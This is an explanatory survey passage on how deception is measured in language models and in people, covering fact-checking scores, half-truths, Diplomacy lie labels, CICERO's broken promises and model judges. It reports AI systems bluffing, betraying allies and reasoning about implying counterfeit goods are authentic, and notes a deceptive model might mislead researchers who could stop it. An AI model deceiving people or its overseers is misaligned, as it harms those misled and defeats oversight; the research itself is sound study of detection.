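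The score also rewards saying little. A seller who writes only "The house was built in 1962" gets 100%. Two methods from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, correct for this by adding a kind of recall. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* the number that a good answer should contain, recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, and *F1@K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With *K* = 8, the longer description has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@8 of 0.57, while the single sentence has an F1@8 of 0.22. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence on the web. It sets *K* to the median number of supported claims in the answers of the models being compared, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains.

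This creates an incentive to pad answers with irrelevant facts. If the source is the web and the seller adds that octopuses have three hearts and that Los Angeles County is the most populous in the USA, precision and F1@8 both rise to 6/8. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and found such padding. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the methods that produced long answers. The choices of evidence source, *K* and judge model each changed the results more than any of the training methods did.

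Newer versions of the approach mostly try to reduce computation or to lose less context when splitting sentences. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole where possible. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects. If the map is compact, a language model checks the whole sentence. If the map contains a chain of more than three links, or falls into separate parts, the model checks the links one by one and searches again for evidence on any it could not settle. In the paper's tests, this method gave the best average results across five underlying language models.

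Combining the verdicts on individual claims into a verdict on a sentence requires another choice. *DeepFact* (2026) labels a sentence contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, and otherwise inconclusive if any claim is inconclusive. It then merges the two labels into "unsupported". Under this rule, both of the seller's sentences fail, and the text's score drops from 67% to 0%. The first sentence fails because of the garage and the second because of the school, which may well exist.

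### Truth and support

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true, because a source can be incomplete or wrong. Min and colleagues deliberately measure support. They argue that because sources disagree, the truth of a statement should depend on a source that its readers trust. The distinction also matters for measuring deception, because checking a claim against a source that the speaker had gives some evidence about what the speaker believed.

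Suppose each seller in the garage example has a listing for the house. The liar's listing correctly says that there is no garage. In the accidental truth, the listing says the same, but only because it predates the builders' work. The honest mistake now has two versions, since the seller may have misread a correct listing or correctly read a wrong one.

| Case | Checked against the house | Checked against the seller's listing |
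|---|---|---|
| Lie | Refuted | Refuted |
| Honest mistake, listing misread | Refuted | Refuted |
| Honest mistake, listing wrong | Refuted | Supported |
| Misleading truth | Supported | Supported, or not enough information |
| Accidental truth | Supported | Refuted |

On the traditional definition, only the first and last sellers lied. Checking claims against the house catches one of them and wrongly flags both honest mistakes. Checking against the listing catches both liars and clears the seller whose listing was wrong. It still flags the seller who misread the listing, because the method assumes that a speaker read, understood and believed the source. It also doesn't detect the misleading truth. But a speaker who contradicts information they had at least had the chance to know better, which isn't true of everyone who gets a fact wrong.

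A researcher can put the source in a language model's prompt and know that the model had access to it, but it is much harder to establish what the model retained from its training text.

### Fact-checking a conversation

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) compares replies with their sources. Its dataset, BEGIN, contains about 12,000 replies by four dialogue systems that were given a background passage and the previous turn of a conversation. Annotators labelled each reply as fully supported by the passage, generic ("I don't know about that"), or containing something the passage did not support, even if it was true. The last category made up 70.1% of the replies.

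Few of these look like lies. In one conversation, the passage included the number of *Pokémon* episodes and the fact that Ringo Starr and George Carlin had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The system replied that Starr had created *Pokémon*, that Carlin had directed it, and that it had appeared on television in 1952. Dziri and colleagues note that more than 60% of the human replies in the training conversations also contained information that the passage did not support, so the systems may have learned this from people. These were small models by current standards, and the 70% figure doesn't indicate how often newer ones depart from a source. The example shows that a system can contradict a source in its prompt out of confusion, even though such an error is closer to lying than a mistake about the world is.

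*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adapted the FEVER approach to conversation. Its 22,245 claims continue conversations in which one person has access to Wikipedia and tells a curious partner about a topic. In one example, somebody asks whether the other speaker has ever been to Ireland, and a possible reply is that the speaker has not, followed by "It is an island in the north Atlantic right?" The program has to ignore the personal remark, recognise a factual claim in what looks like a question, and work out that "it" means Ireland. When the search included the earlier turns, the best method found a page with the right evidence in 75% of cases, up from 61%.

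People also find it hard to decide whether a reply contains anything checkable. Annotators' agreement on this was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim that caused difficulty was that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time. A checker trained on FEVER and on revisions to Wikipedia chose the right label 58% of the time when it had the correct evidence, and 46% when it relied on retrieved evidence. The best system, which Gupta and colleagues trained on artificially altered dialogue, reached 69% and 52%, compared with 33% for guessing.

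A checker can misjudge a plainly stated fact when an opinion appears next to it. One speaker said that Dave Grohl had been in the band Them Crooked Vultures and that it was not one of his best groups. He did co-found the band, according to Wikipedia, but several checkers labelled the reply refuted, apparently because of the word "not".

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 automatic methods for checking whether a text is consistent with its source, using 11 datasets that included FEVER, DialFact and an early version of BEGIN. Counting shared words had an AUROC of 0.86 on BEGIN but only 0.52 on FEVER, where a false claim may repeat most of the evidence's words. Models trained to decide whether one text follows from another did well across the datasets, as did methods that generate questions from the text, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. The three best methods had average AUROCs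 of about 0.81, and combining them gave 0.86. Of 80 texts that all three had apparently misjudged, 35 turned out to have wrong human labels.

Personal remarks caused errors here as well, in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies that the researchers examined by hand. One speaker said, "I've never heard of stamps", and then correctly explained the word "philately". The methods marked the reply inconsistent because the source did not confirm the remark about stamps.

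The obvious fix is to exclude personal remarks, as DialFact does by labeling every reply without a checkable fact "not enough information". That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it leaves out the lies people often tell about themselves. A seller who falsely says "I have another offer" or "I never had trouble with the roof" may deceive the buyer more effectively than one who falsely claims the house has a garage, yet neither statement can be checked against Wikipedia. Nor can promises, such as CICERO's promise in *Diplomacy* to defend England.

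### How accuracy scores became deception scores

Fact-checking became a way to measure deception in language models partly because some definitions of deception do not require intent. Shi and colleagues distinguish *strategic* deception, in which a model selects misleading output to advance an objective, from *behavioural* deception, in which misleading output is a side effect of training. They list FActScore and TruthfulQA among the main benchmarks for behavioural deception.

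TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best model in the original tests answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that leading models still do much worse than people, but they cite only the original paper, which did not test current models. The questions have also been public for five years, so a high score today might partly reflect memorised answers.

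Researchers still use TruthfulQA, mostly as a test of accuracy. Amatya and colleagues included all 817 of its questions in their comparison of five training methods. Two of the methods lowered the model's accuracy on these questions by about 25 and 18 percentage points, although both were supposed to make it more factual. A model's TruthfulQA score can evidently drop a long way without anyone training it to mislead.

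The *falsehood count* applies the same idea to conversations. If a speaker makes *T* utterances, and *F<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when utterance *t* contains false information and 0 when it does not, then

falsehood count = (*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> + … + *F<sub>T</sub>*) / *T*

If a seller makes ten utterances and invents a garage in one of them, the falsehood count is 0.1. Adding ten pleasantries would halve it without changing what the buyer believes about the house. In the four garage cases, each with one utterance, the score is 1 for the lie and the honest mistake, and 0 for the misleading truth and the accidental truth.

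Abdulhai and colleagues computed this falsehood count for their simulated house sales. It matched human ratings of deception less closely than belief misalignment, which measures how much further from the facts the buyer's beliefs end up. The sellers know the true features of the house, so a false statement about a feature also contradicts what the seller knows. The count is therefore better evidence of lying here than it would be for a chatbot answering history questions, where nobody has established what the chatbot knows.

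Falsity can be a poor sign of deception when writers' beliefs vary, as in the first DeFaBel corpus, whose labels record what the writers believed. According to *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024), about 66% of the 643 deceptive texts argued for a false claim, but so did about 59% of the 388 honest ones. A detector that flagged every text arguing for a false claim would flag about 653, of which some 424 would be deceptive. Its precision would be 65%, only slightly above the 62% of all texts in the corpus that are deceptive. Its Cohen's kappa would be about 0.07, barely above chance.

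The corpus somewhat exaggerates how often people believe the false things they say, because its claims come from a list of common misconceptions. People who say something false about most everyday subjects, such as their own house or job, probably know it is false. Whether a language model also knows depends on the subject and the model, and can't be determined by counting its false statements.

### Misleading with true claims

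A text can also mislead even when every individual claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy then goes out with John. A misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

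One test of fact-checking metrics started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini divided each summary into events, a program shuffled the events to varying degrees, and the model wrote a new, misleading text that presented them in the shuffled order. The metrics had to score the original summaries higher than the misleading texts. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, because the source contains all the individual events. The best existing method, which asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole text, reached 0.64.

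Zheng and colleagues then proposed DoveScore, which also checks the order of events. Its order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that appear in the wrong order. Three events form three pairs, and moving the outing from last place to first puts two of them in the wrong order, so the order score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. DoveScore multiplies the share of correct events by the order score, then averages the result with the share of correct descriptive facts, weighted by the number of events and descriptive facts. If the text also contains one true descriptive fact, its DoveScore is 0.75 × 1 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, whereas its FActScore is 1.

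DoveScore reached an average AUROC of 0.65, hardly better than asking the model about the whole text. These texts arguably do contain a falsehood, because a story that puts the outing first implies or even asserts the wrong order. Extracting "the outing came before the violence" as a separate claim would expose it. On that view, MontageLie shows a defect in how programs split texts rather than a limit of fact-checking. The seller's remark about the two cars is a harder case, because it contains a single true claim, with nothing to reorder.

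That remark is misleading because the seller leaves something out. PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, has long had a rating for statements of this kind. Adair (2012), in *Half-truths fill the air*, reported that "Half True" made up 22% of PolitiFact's national ratings but 32% of its ratings of campaign advertisements. Researchers have since tried to detect half-truths automatically. In an example from *Beware of deception* (2023), a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census leaves out that the government would provide them.

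Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits evidence that would significantly change how plausible its implied message is. They test this on about 15,000 political claims from PolitiFact. In their main example, a politician says that unemployment is at a 50-year low and that this shows the government's policies have succeeded. Their program, TRACER, first sorts the evidence into what the claim presents and what it omits. It then writes out the implied message, here that the economy is doing well, and looks for assumptions behind it, such as that the new jobs are good ones. If the message depends on an assumption, the program searches the omitted evidence for anything relevant to that assumption. Here it finds that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and changes the verdict from true to half-true. The claim also omits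 strong hiring in hotels and shops, but this does not affect the message.

Adding this procedure to an existing fact-checker raised its F1 for half-truths from 0.444 to 0.605. The fact-checker found 67% of them, up from 38%, but PolitiFact gave a different rating to 45% of the claims that the fact-checker called half-true. The evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, so journalists had already done much of the work of finding what was missing.

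Such a program could in principle catch the misleading truth in the garage example. When a buyer asks about a garage, the answer "The last owner kept two cars here" implies that there is one, and the listing shows that there isn't. Tang and colleagues call this implied message the claim's "intent", but it describes what a reader would probably infer. A seller who mentioned the cars without thinking about what the buyer would conclude would get the same verdict, as would a politician who had never seen the figures on part-time work.

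Recent studies suggest that models still have difficulty recognising omission. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading public messages, using only the claim and its context. The models often identified how readers would probably interpret a message and what it was meant to achieve, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when that depended on missing information. *What's Left Unsaid?* found similar weaknesses in models that judged news previews, usually because of missing background. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), selected and reordered fragments of truthful evidence misled AI agents themselves into accepting false accounts of news events.

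Accuracy scores can reward omission. Amatya and colleagues found that one published model declined most questions in the SimpleQA test, and its score rose because the metric excluded refusals. Declining to answer a trivia question is often honest, but a seller who changes the subject whenever a buyer asks about damp can deceive the buyer without adding to a count of falsehoods.

Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for language models and found that they largely share this gap. Three touch on misleading truths, but none makes them its main subject. One has a category for misdirection in a social deduction game, another covers models that go along with a user's framing, and the third covers unethical persuasion strategies. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of designing such tests. To test for omission, designers have to specify what the model should have said, and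 to test for misleading truths, they have to predict what a reader would infer. The survey suggests giving every benchmark of factual claims two companion versions, one to check whether the model reported all the relevant facts and one to check whether it framed them fairly.

### Whether the cause of a falsehood matters

Defenders of these scores can reply that falsehoods harm people whatever caused them. Someone who buys a house for a garage that does not exist is no better off if the seller misread the listing than if the seller had lied. Shi and colleagues take roughly this view and describe their aim as "operational, not philosophical".

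There is plenty of evidence that false claims by language models cause harm. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points to court filings by prominent law firms that contained AI-invented material as recently as April 2026. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models named nonexistent software packages when writing code. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of all package mentions were invented, no better than the rate for the best model of 2024. An attacker who publishes malicious code under one of these invented names could infect anyone who follows the model's advice. A falsehood rate is a good measure of this danger, regardless of whether the model believed the package existed.

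The reply works less well when someone has to decide what to do about the falsehoods. Shi and colleagues themselves argue that side effects of training call for better training signals and better-calibrated confidence, while strategic deception calls for constraints on a model's objectives and ways to detect goals that diverge from its developers'. A clearer listing would fix the mistaken seller's error but wouldn't stop the liar, who already has a correct one. The distinction also affects how far to trust the speaker's other statements, including those nobody can check. For this reason, MASK, a 2025 benchmark, scores a model's honesty separately from its accuracy by comparing its statements with its own beliefs.

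## Labels from the people in the conversation

Fact-checking alone cannot show whether a speaker believed a false statement or meant to keep a promise, but the speaker usually knows. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) therefore had people label their own lies while they played the board game *Diplomacy*.

In *Diplomacy*, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then submit orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. An attack often needs support from another player's units, so players need allies. But they don't have to keep their promises, and they can often gain by breaking them.

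Senders marked each message as truthful or a lie, and receivers marked whether they suspected a lie. The instructions described lying as saying something you know is false to try to deceive the listener. A message that mixed truth and lies counted as a lie. In one game, Russia opened by proposing an alliance to Turkey and soon agreed to demilitarise the Black Sea. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed both.

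The table shows the four combinations of the two labels for 2,475 messages from the two games that the researchers set aside for testing. They published the counts for lies. The counts for honest messages follow from the total and the players' F1, so rounding could make them wrong by one or two.

| | Receiver believed it | Receiver suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender was honest | 2,144 | 124 |
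| Sender lied | 165 | 42 |

Receivers caught only 42 of the 207 lies, and of the messages they suspected, three-quarters were honest. A lie in the first column fooled the receiver about whether the sender was sincere, but the labels do not record what the receiver believed about the sender's plans.

If the sellers in the garage example labelled their own statements, their labels would separate the lie from the honest mistake, because the mistaken seller would mark the statement truthful. The seller of the house with the new garage would mark their own statement a lie. The seller who mentioned the two cars could mark that remark truthful under these instructions, because it contains nothing false. The buyer believes all four sellers, so the buyer would give all their statements the same label.

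### Scoring a detector when lies are rare

Later papers give different sizes for this corpus. Velutharambath and Klinger mention more than 13,000 messages in their text but list 17,289 in a table. The smaller figure matches the 13,132 messages in the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used for training, and the larger one covers all 12 games. The same table lists 887 lies, or 5.1% of all messages. The training games contain 591 lies, or 4.5%, so the rate in the other three games must be about 7%. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) combines the 4.5% rate with the total for all 12 games.

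Because so few of the messages were lies, accuracy again favours believing everything. Players judged 88% of the test messages correctly, but would have got 92% by believing every message. F1 for lies avoids this problem because it leaves out honest messages correctly judged honest. The players' F1 was 0.225, and believing everything would have scored 0.

The best model from 2020 reached 0.26, slightly better than the players. It was a neural network that also used the preceding messages and the difference between the two players' scores. The context helped, for example, when France told Austria that it was worried about an alliance between Russia and Turkey. The model correctly classified this as a lie only when its input included the previous message, which asked whether Austria was cooperating with Turkey.

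Kuwar and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier on wording and game features. They treated only the messages marked as lies as reliably labelled, and assumed that the rest were a mixture of honest messages and lies. They report a *macro F1*, the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for honest messages, of 0.60. The F1 for honest messages is high for almost any detector that flags few messages, so a detector that flags none has a macro F1 of about 0.48. If the new classifier's F1 for honest messages was about 0.95, its F1 for lies was only about 0.25. The best model from 2020 had a macro F1 of 0.58. Kuwar and colleagues report a larger improvement because they compare their classifier with older kinds of model that they ran themselves, which scored at most 0.55.

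### Comparing promises with moves

Most conversations come without labels from the speakers, but in a game, researchers can compare what players say with what they then do. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) identified betrayals in 249 online games of *Diplomacy* from the moves alone. They looked for pairs of players who had supported each other for at least three seasons of game time before one turned on the other, and matched each betrayal with a similar friendship that lasted.

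Before a betrayal, the future betrayer expressed more positive sentiment than the victim and used fewer words about planning, such as "next" and "thereafter". There was weaker evidence that the betrayer was also more polite. The lasting friendships did not show these imbalances. But the moves do not show when the betrayer decided to attack, so some of the friendly messages may have been sincere.

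Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used a more specific measure to study CICERO, Meta's *Diplomacy* program. They trained a parser, a program that translates sentences into a formal notation, to extract the orders that players promised to give. If player *i* promises player *j* an order *a*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the set of orders that *i* finally submits, then

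broken commitment = 1 if *a* is not in *A<sub>i</sub>*, and 0 otherwise

For example, if Germany agrees to move its fleet to Sweden but attacks England in Norway, the score is 1. Agreeing to somebody else's suggestion counts as a promise.

The researchers applied this to 24 games, each between CICERO and two to four people. The people also labelled the messages they sent and received. They had looser instructions than the players in 2020 and could mark anything they felt was deceptive. CICERO did not label its messages. The table gives each count as a share of the messages in its row.

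| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Marked as lies by sender | Suspected by receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | no labels |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | no labels | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | no labels | no labels |

The three measures give different results. By their own account, people lied to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other, yet they broke slightly fewer commitments to it. They suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke commitments about half as often as they did. Their suspicions of each other were also unreliable, since the senders had marked only five of the 162 suspected messages as lies. CICERO did betray England in the game that Park and colleagues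 describe, but these figures suggest that it breaks specific promises less often than people do.

One reason for the disagreement is that the broken-commitment score covers only promises about particular moves. In one game, a human player in charge of Italy deceived CICERO, which was playing Turkey, by agreeing to an alliance. The score missed this because Italy had not promised any particular move.

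The detector also makes mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 that they considered lies. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28, for a precision of 51% and a recall of 71%. Some of its false alarms came from the parser. In one case, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed, if another unit forced it out of Serbia. The parser turned this into a promise to move to Serbia, so the detector recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not move there. Because about half of the flags were wrong, the small differences in the table could partly reflect how easily the parser handles messages from each kind of player.

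### Why a speaker might break a promise

Even with a perfect parser, counting broken commitments would not measure lying. In another game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France replied, "Yes, we can do that," marked the message truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. England said it was holding London, marked this truthful, and moved its army to Edinburgh. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite these cases as evidence that players' labels are not always correct, but also note that a player may be honest at first and break the promise later. If France changed its mind after replying, both its label and the broken-commitment score are correct, because the label concerns what France intended when it wrote the message and the score concerns what it did afterwards.

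The table shows how the two measures treat four kinds of promise, assuming that the sender labels them accurately.

| What happened | Intention when promising | Promised order given? | Sender's label | Broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | To break the promise | No | Lie | 1 |
| Change of mind | To keep it | No | Truthful | 1 |
| Failure to carry out the plan | To keep it | No | Truthful | 1 |
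| Abandoned lie | To break it | Yes | Lie | 0 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues knowingly count some changes of mind as deception. In their example, Germany agrees to move to Sweden but later decides to defend Denmark against France, and does not tell England. They argue that the promise still affects England's beliefs and decisions. Germany's silence is deception in the broad sense, but it is deception in the strict sense only if Germany keeps quiet to maintain England's false belief.

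Records of the players' plans would help distinguish these cases. CICERO first chooses a set of moves, and its language model then writes messages based on them. The researchers logged these moves and asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation. They used the plans to measure persuasion, counting a player as persuaded if the player adopted a suggested order that was not in the original plan. The same records could show whether a promise contradicted the sender's plan. This evidence would be weaker for people, because their plans could change during the negotiation before they made the promise.

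Failures to carry out a plan are a particular problem when language models play the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had several models play eight games each and reports that they broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. These rates are not comparable with the roughly 1% in the CICERO study, which is a share of all messages. They also include failures to act, which can have nothing to do with deception. With early instructions, 59% of the orders from one model, Mistral-Small, told a unit to stay where it was. Better instructions reduced this to 24%. A model that leaves its units in place will break any promise to move them, whether or not it meant to keep it. The paper describes its betrayal rates as "baseline inconsistency rates".

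*Age of LLM* (2026) tested models on a strategy game in which they could exchange free messages. Two models, MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, bluffed in about half of the messages they sent near the end of games they were losing, claiming strength they did not have. The study calls this genuine deception because nobody had told the models to bluff. This rules out simple obedience, but the claims could still have been mistakes, since players saw only part of the map and a losing model might have misjudged its position. Two other models almost never bluffed, but comparing messages with the state of the game does not show whether they were more honest or just better informed.

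### Offers that are too good to be true

A broken-commitment score is only available after the promise has been broken. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, try to warn the listener while they can still refuse. In one of their examples, Austria offers to support another player's attack on Kiel in return for support for its own attack on Bulgaria, but does not give the support it promised.

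The method first uses a parser to extract the orders the proposer promises and the orders the proposer wants from the listener in return. It then uses CICERO to suggest what each player might do instead and to estimate how well each would do under different combinations of orders. Suppose the estimates are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Listener | Proposer | Value to listener | Value to proposer |
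|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own plan | Keeps promise | 0.20 | not needed |
| Accepts offer | Keeps promise | 0.30 | not needed |
| Accepts offer | Breaks promise | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Follows own plan | Breaks promise | not needed | 0.20 |

Three differences describe the offer:

- *Bait* is what the listener would gain by accepting if the proposer kept the promise: 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.
- *Switch* is what the listener, having accepted, would lose if the proposer broke it: 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.
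- *Edge* is what a proposer who breaks the promise would gain from the listener's acceptance: 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

All three values are positive, so the offer is attractive, risky to accept and profitable to break. A neural network combines these values with a numerical representation of the message's wording to determine whether to flag the message. The researchers trained the network on messages from the 2020 corpus and tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies.

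| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual method | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| Same, with some proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |
| Best model from the 2020 study | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the message with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |

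The method caught 19 of the 80 lies with one false alarm. When asked directly, Llama flagged nearly half of all messages, and its precision was barely above the 8% expected from random flagging. But Llama is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

The precision is impressive but uncertain, because it rests on only 20 flagged messages. The training and test messages also came from the same set of games, so the classifier might have learned something about particular players or games. The 2020 study tested its models on separate games. None of the reported comparisons separates the contribution of the three values from that of the wording.

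The researchers wanted to catch as many lies as possible, but the method missed three-quarters of them. For 41 of the 61 missed lies, the parser had produced no proposal to evaluate. Many lies in *Diplomacy*, such as false excuses or declarations of friendship, are not offers. In a rough sorting by keywords, only about a third of the lies contained words such as "move" or "support".

In the one false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet on the defensive. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. The three values measure opportunity and motive, which an honest ally may also have.

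Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried the method on a large collection of games from Meta that has no lie labels. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and judged 73% of the flags correct. This supports the method for predicting broken promises, but some of those senders may have changed their minds rather than lied.

### Whether speakers can label their own lies

The players' labels have weaknesses too. Players in the 2020 study could earn $10 for having the most successful lies, meaning messages they had marked as lies and the receiver had believed. This gave them a small incentive to mark honest messages as lies. The researchers monitored the games and found nobody abusing the system. People can also disagree about what counts as a lie. In one message marked as a lie, Italy asked Germany whether they were still friends and claimed that "every single message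 I've sent you all game has been truth". The label does not show which part Italy considered false.

In the CICERO study, experts independently labelled 1,611 of the players' messages. The players had marked 75 of them as lies and the experts marked 16, but only three messages were marked by both. The two sets of labels agree on 95% of messages, yet Cohen's kappa is only 0.05. The players may still have been right about the other 72, since a false declaration of friendship need not leave any trace in the moves. The 13 messages that only the experts marked could include changes of mind, careless labels and lies that the players did not want to admit. Some careless labels are likely, since players had only ten minutes per turn to negotiate and label their messages.

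Researchers can also ask a language model whether it has just lied, but its answer is weaker evidence than a player's label. A player who plans a betrayal knows about the plan while writing the message and can use that knowledge to label it. A model's answer may not reflect whatever produced the earlier message, because the model could infer a plausible answer from the conversation, as an outside judge would. Its training may also make it likely to deny lying whether or not it lied.

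Models and players may also have different incentives to label their messages honestly. The players' labels were for the researchers, and admitting a lie did not warn the opponent. A model that misled someone to achieve a goal might have the same reason to mislead a researcher who could stop it. Telling the model beforehand that it will have to label its messages might change what it writes. Researchers also could not measure how often its labels are right without independent evidence of its lies, which the labels were meant to provide.

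CICERO's logged moves are better evidence than a self-report, because the program uses them to write its messages. A chatbot that generates its promises directly as text has no separate list of planned moves to compare them with.

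## Ratings by human and model judges

If speakers' labels for their own statements are missing or unreliable, researchers can have a person or a language model read each text and judge whether it is deceptive or rate how deceptive it is.

### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a speaker makes *T* utterances. Let *D<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if the judge calls utterance *t* deceptive and 0 otherwise, and let *R<sub>t</sub>* be the judge's rating of that utterance from 1 (not deceptive) to 5 (very deceptive). Then

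deception count = (*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> + … + *D<sub>T</sub>*) / *T*

deception rating = (*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *R<sub>T</sub>*) / *T*

Abdulhai and colleagues used a language model as the judge to compute both the deception count and the deception rating for their simulated conversations. For the count, the judge receives the speaker's role and the response, then has to answer yes or no to whether the response is meant to deceive the other party, and explain why. The prompt for the rating contains the same question, followed by a request for a number from 1 to 5. The prompt for the falsehood count also refers to intent, with the phrase "deliberately false information", although the formula mentions only false information. A judge that took this wording literally would not count an honest mistake as a falsehood.

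The table shows how an imaginary judge might assess five statements by a seller whose house has no garage and stands on a busy road.

| Seller's statement | Deceptive? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "The house was built in 1962" | No | 1 |
| "There is a garage" | Yes | 5 |
| "You may hear the occasional car" | Yes | 3 |
| "There is an excellent bakery nearby" (when asked about noise) | No | 2 |
| "You can view the house on Saturday" | No | 1 |

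The deception count is 2/5, or 0.4, and the deception rating is 12/5, or 2.4. If a slightly stricter judge also called the remark about the bakery deceptive, the count would rise to 0.6. The rating is less sensitive to the judge's threshold, but a serious lie can be averaged out by harmless remarks. A seller who invents a garage and then makes four innocent statements gets a rating of 1.8, which is lower than the 2.0 for a seller who makes five slightly evasive statements, each rated 2.

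The two scores can also differ a lot in practice. Abdulhai and colleagues scored conversations between a nutritionist and a patient on a scale from 0 to 1. The average count was 0.12 and the average rating was 0.44.

Judging one utterance at a time makes omissions easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. No single reply contains a lie, and the deception count is 0.

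Another example is less clearly a failure of the judge. In the simulation, cutting out carbohydrates is assumed to boost energy. The nutritionist says that it can lower energy at first but may help in the long run, and that many people do better on a balanced diet. Abdulhai and colleagues consider this moderately deceptive, but the judge's ratings averaged about 1. However, the judge was asked about intent, and a hedged answer that resembles ordinary dietary advice is weak evidence of intent to deceive.

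### What the judge can see

A judge who sees only the words has to rely on how they sound. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave their judge the facts, which help it find false statements. But as with fact-checking, the facts alone do not show why a speaker made a false statement.

A speaker's private instructions are evidence of its aim. If the speaker was told to lie about the garage, a false claim about it is unlikely to be a mistake. But a model may not follow its instructions. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to give factually incorrect answers to questions from three benchmarks. Their judge labeled 64% to 100% of the responses deceptive, depending on the model, the benchmark and the wording of the instruction. In some of the other responses, the model refused or openly stated that its answer was wrong. A judge that inferred deception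 from the instruction alone would have labeled these deceptive too.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal what they take to be true and what they are trying to do. In one test, the model Qwen3-32B played a salesperson with counterfeit luxury goods. Its reasoning described "subtly implying authenticity", and its final answer recommended describing the product's appearance without naming a brand. Every sentence in such an advertisement could be true. The judge flagged the answer as deceptive. However, the scenario also made this verdict easier, because its question was how to make customers believe the item was authentic.

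The judge in this study, GPT-5-Nano, receives the question, a reference answer, the model's reasoning and its final answer. Its instructions are much longer than those of Abdulhai and colleagues. It must identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence suggests a deliberate attempt rather than a mistake. It must also consider ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, openly harmful advice, and a deceptive plan that the model considered but rejected. If the evidence is unclear, it must not flag the response, so an unflagged response is not necessarily honest.

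These instructions still leave room for interpretation. In another test, Qwen was told to give a wrong answer about which of two patients a doctor should treat first. It chose to save a scientist rather than a convicted criminal, and its reasoning included the phrase "pretending it's correct". The judge did not flag the answer because it treated the answer as an openly argued ethical position rather than a false claim.

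### How well people detect lies

Psychologists can test judges more strictly than this, because they can ask people to lie or tell the truth and so know which statements are lies. The standard reference is a meta-analysis of 206 studies and 24,483 judges by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who judged statements without training or aids were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of honest statements.

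If half the statements are lies, these figures mean that people call 57% of statements honest, a mild truth bias, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.08. If 10% are lies, only about 12% of the statements people call lies are lies, barely above the 10% expected from picking statements at random.

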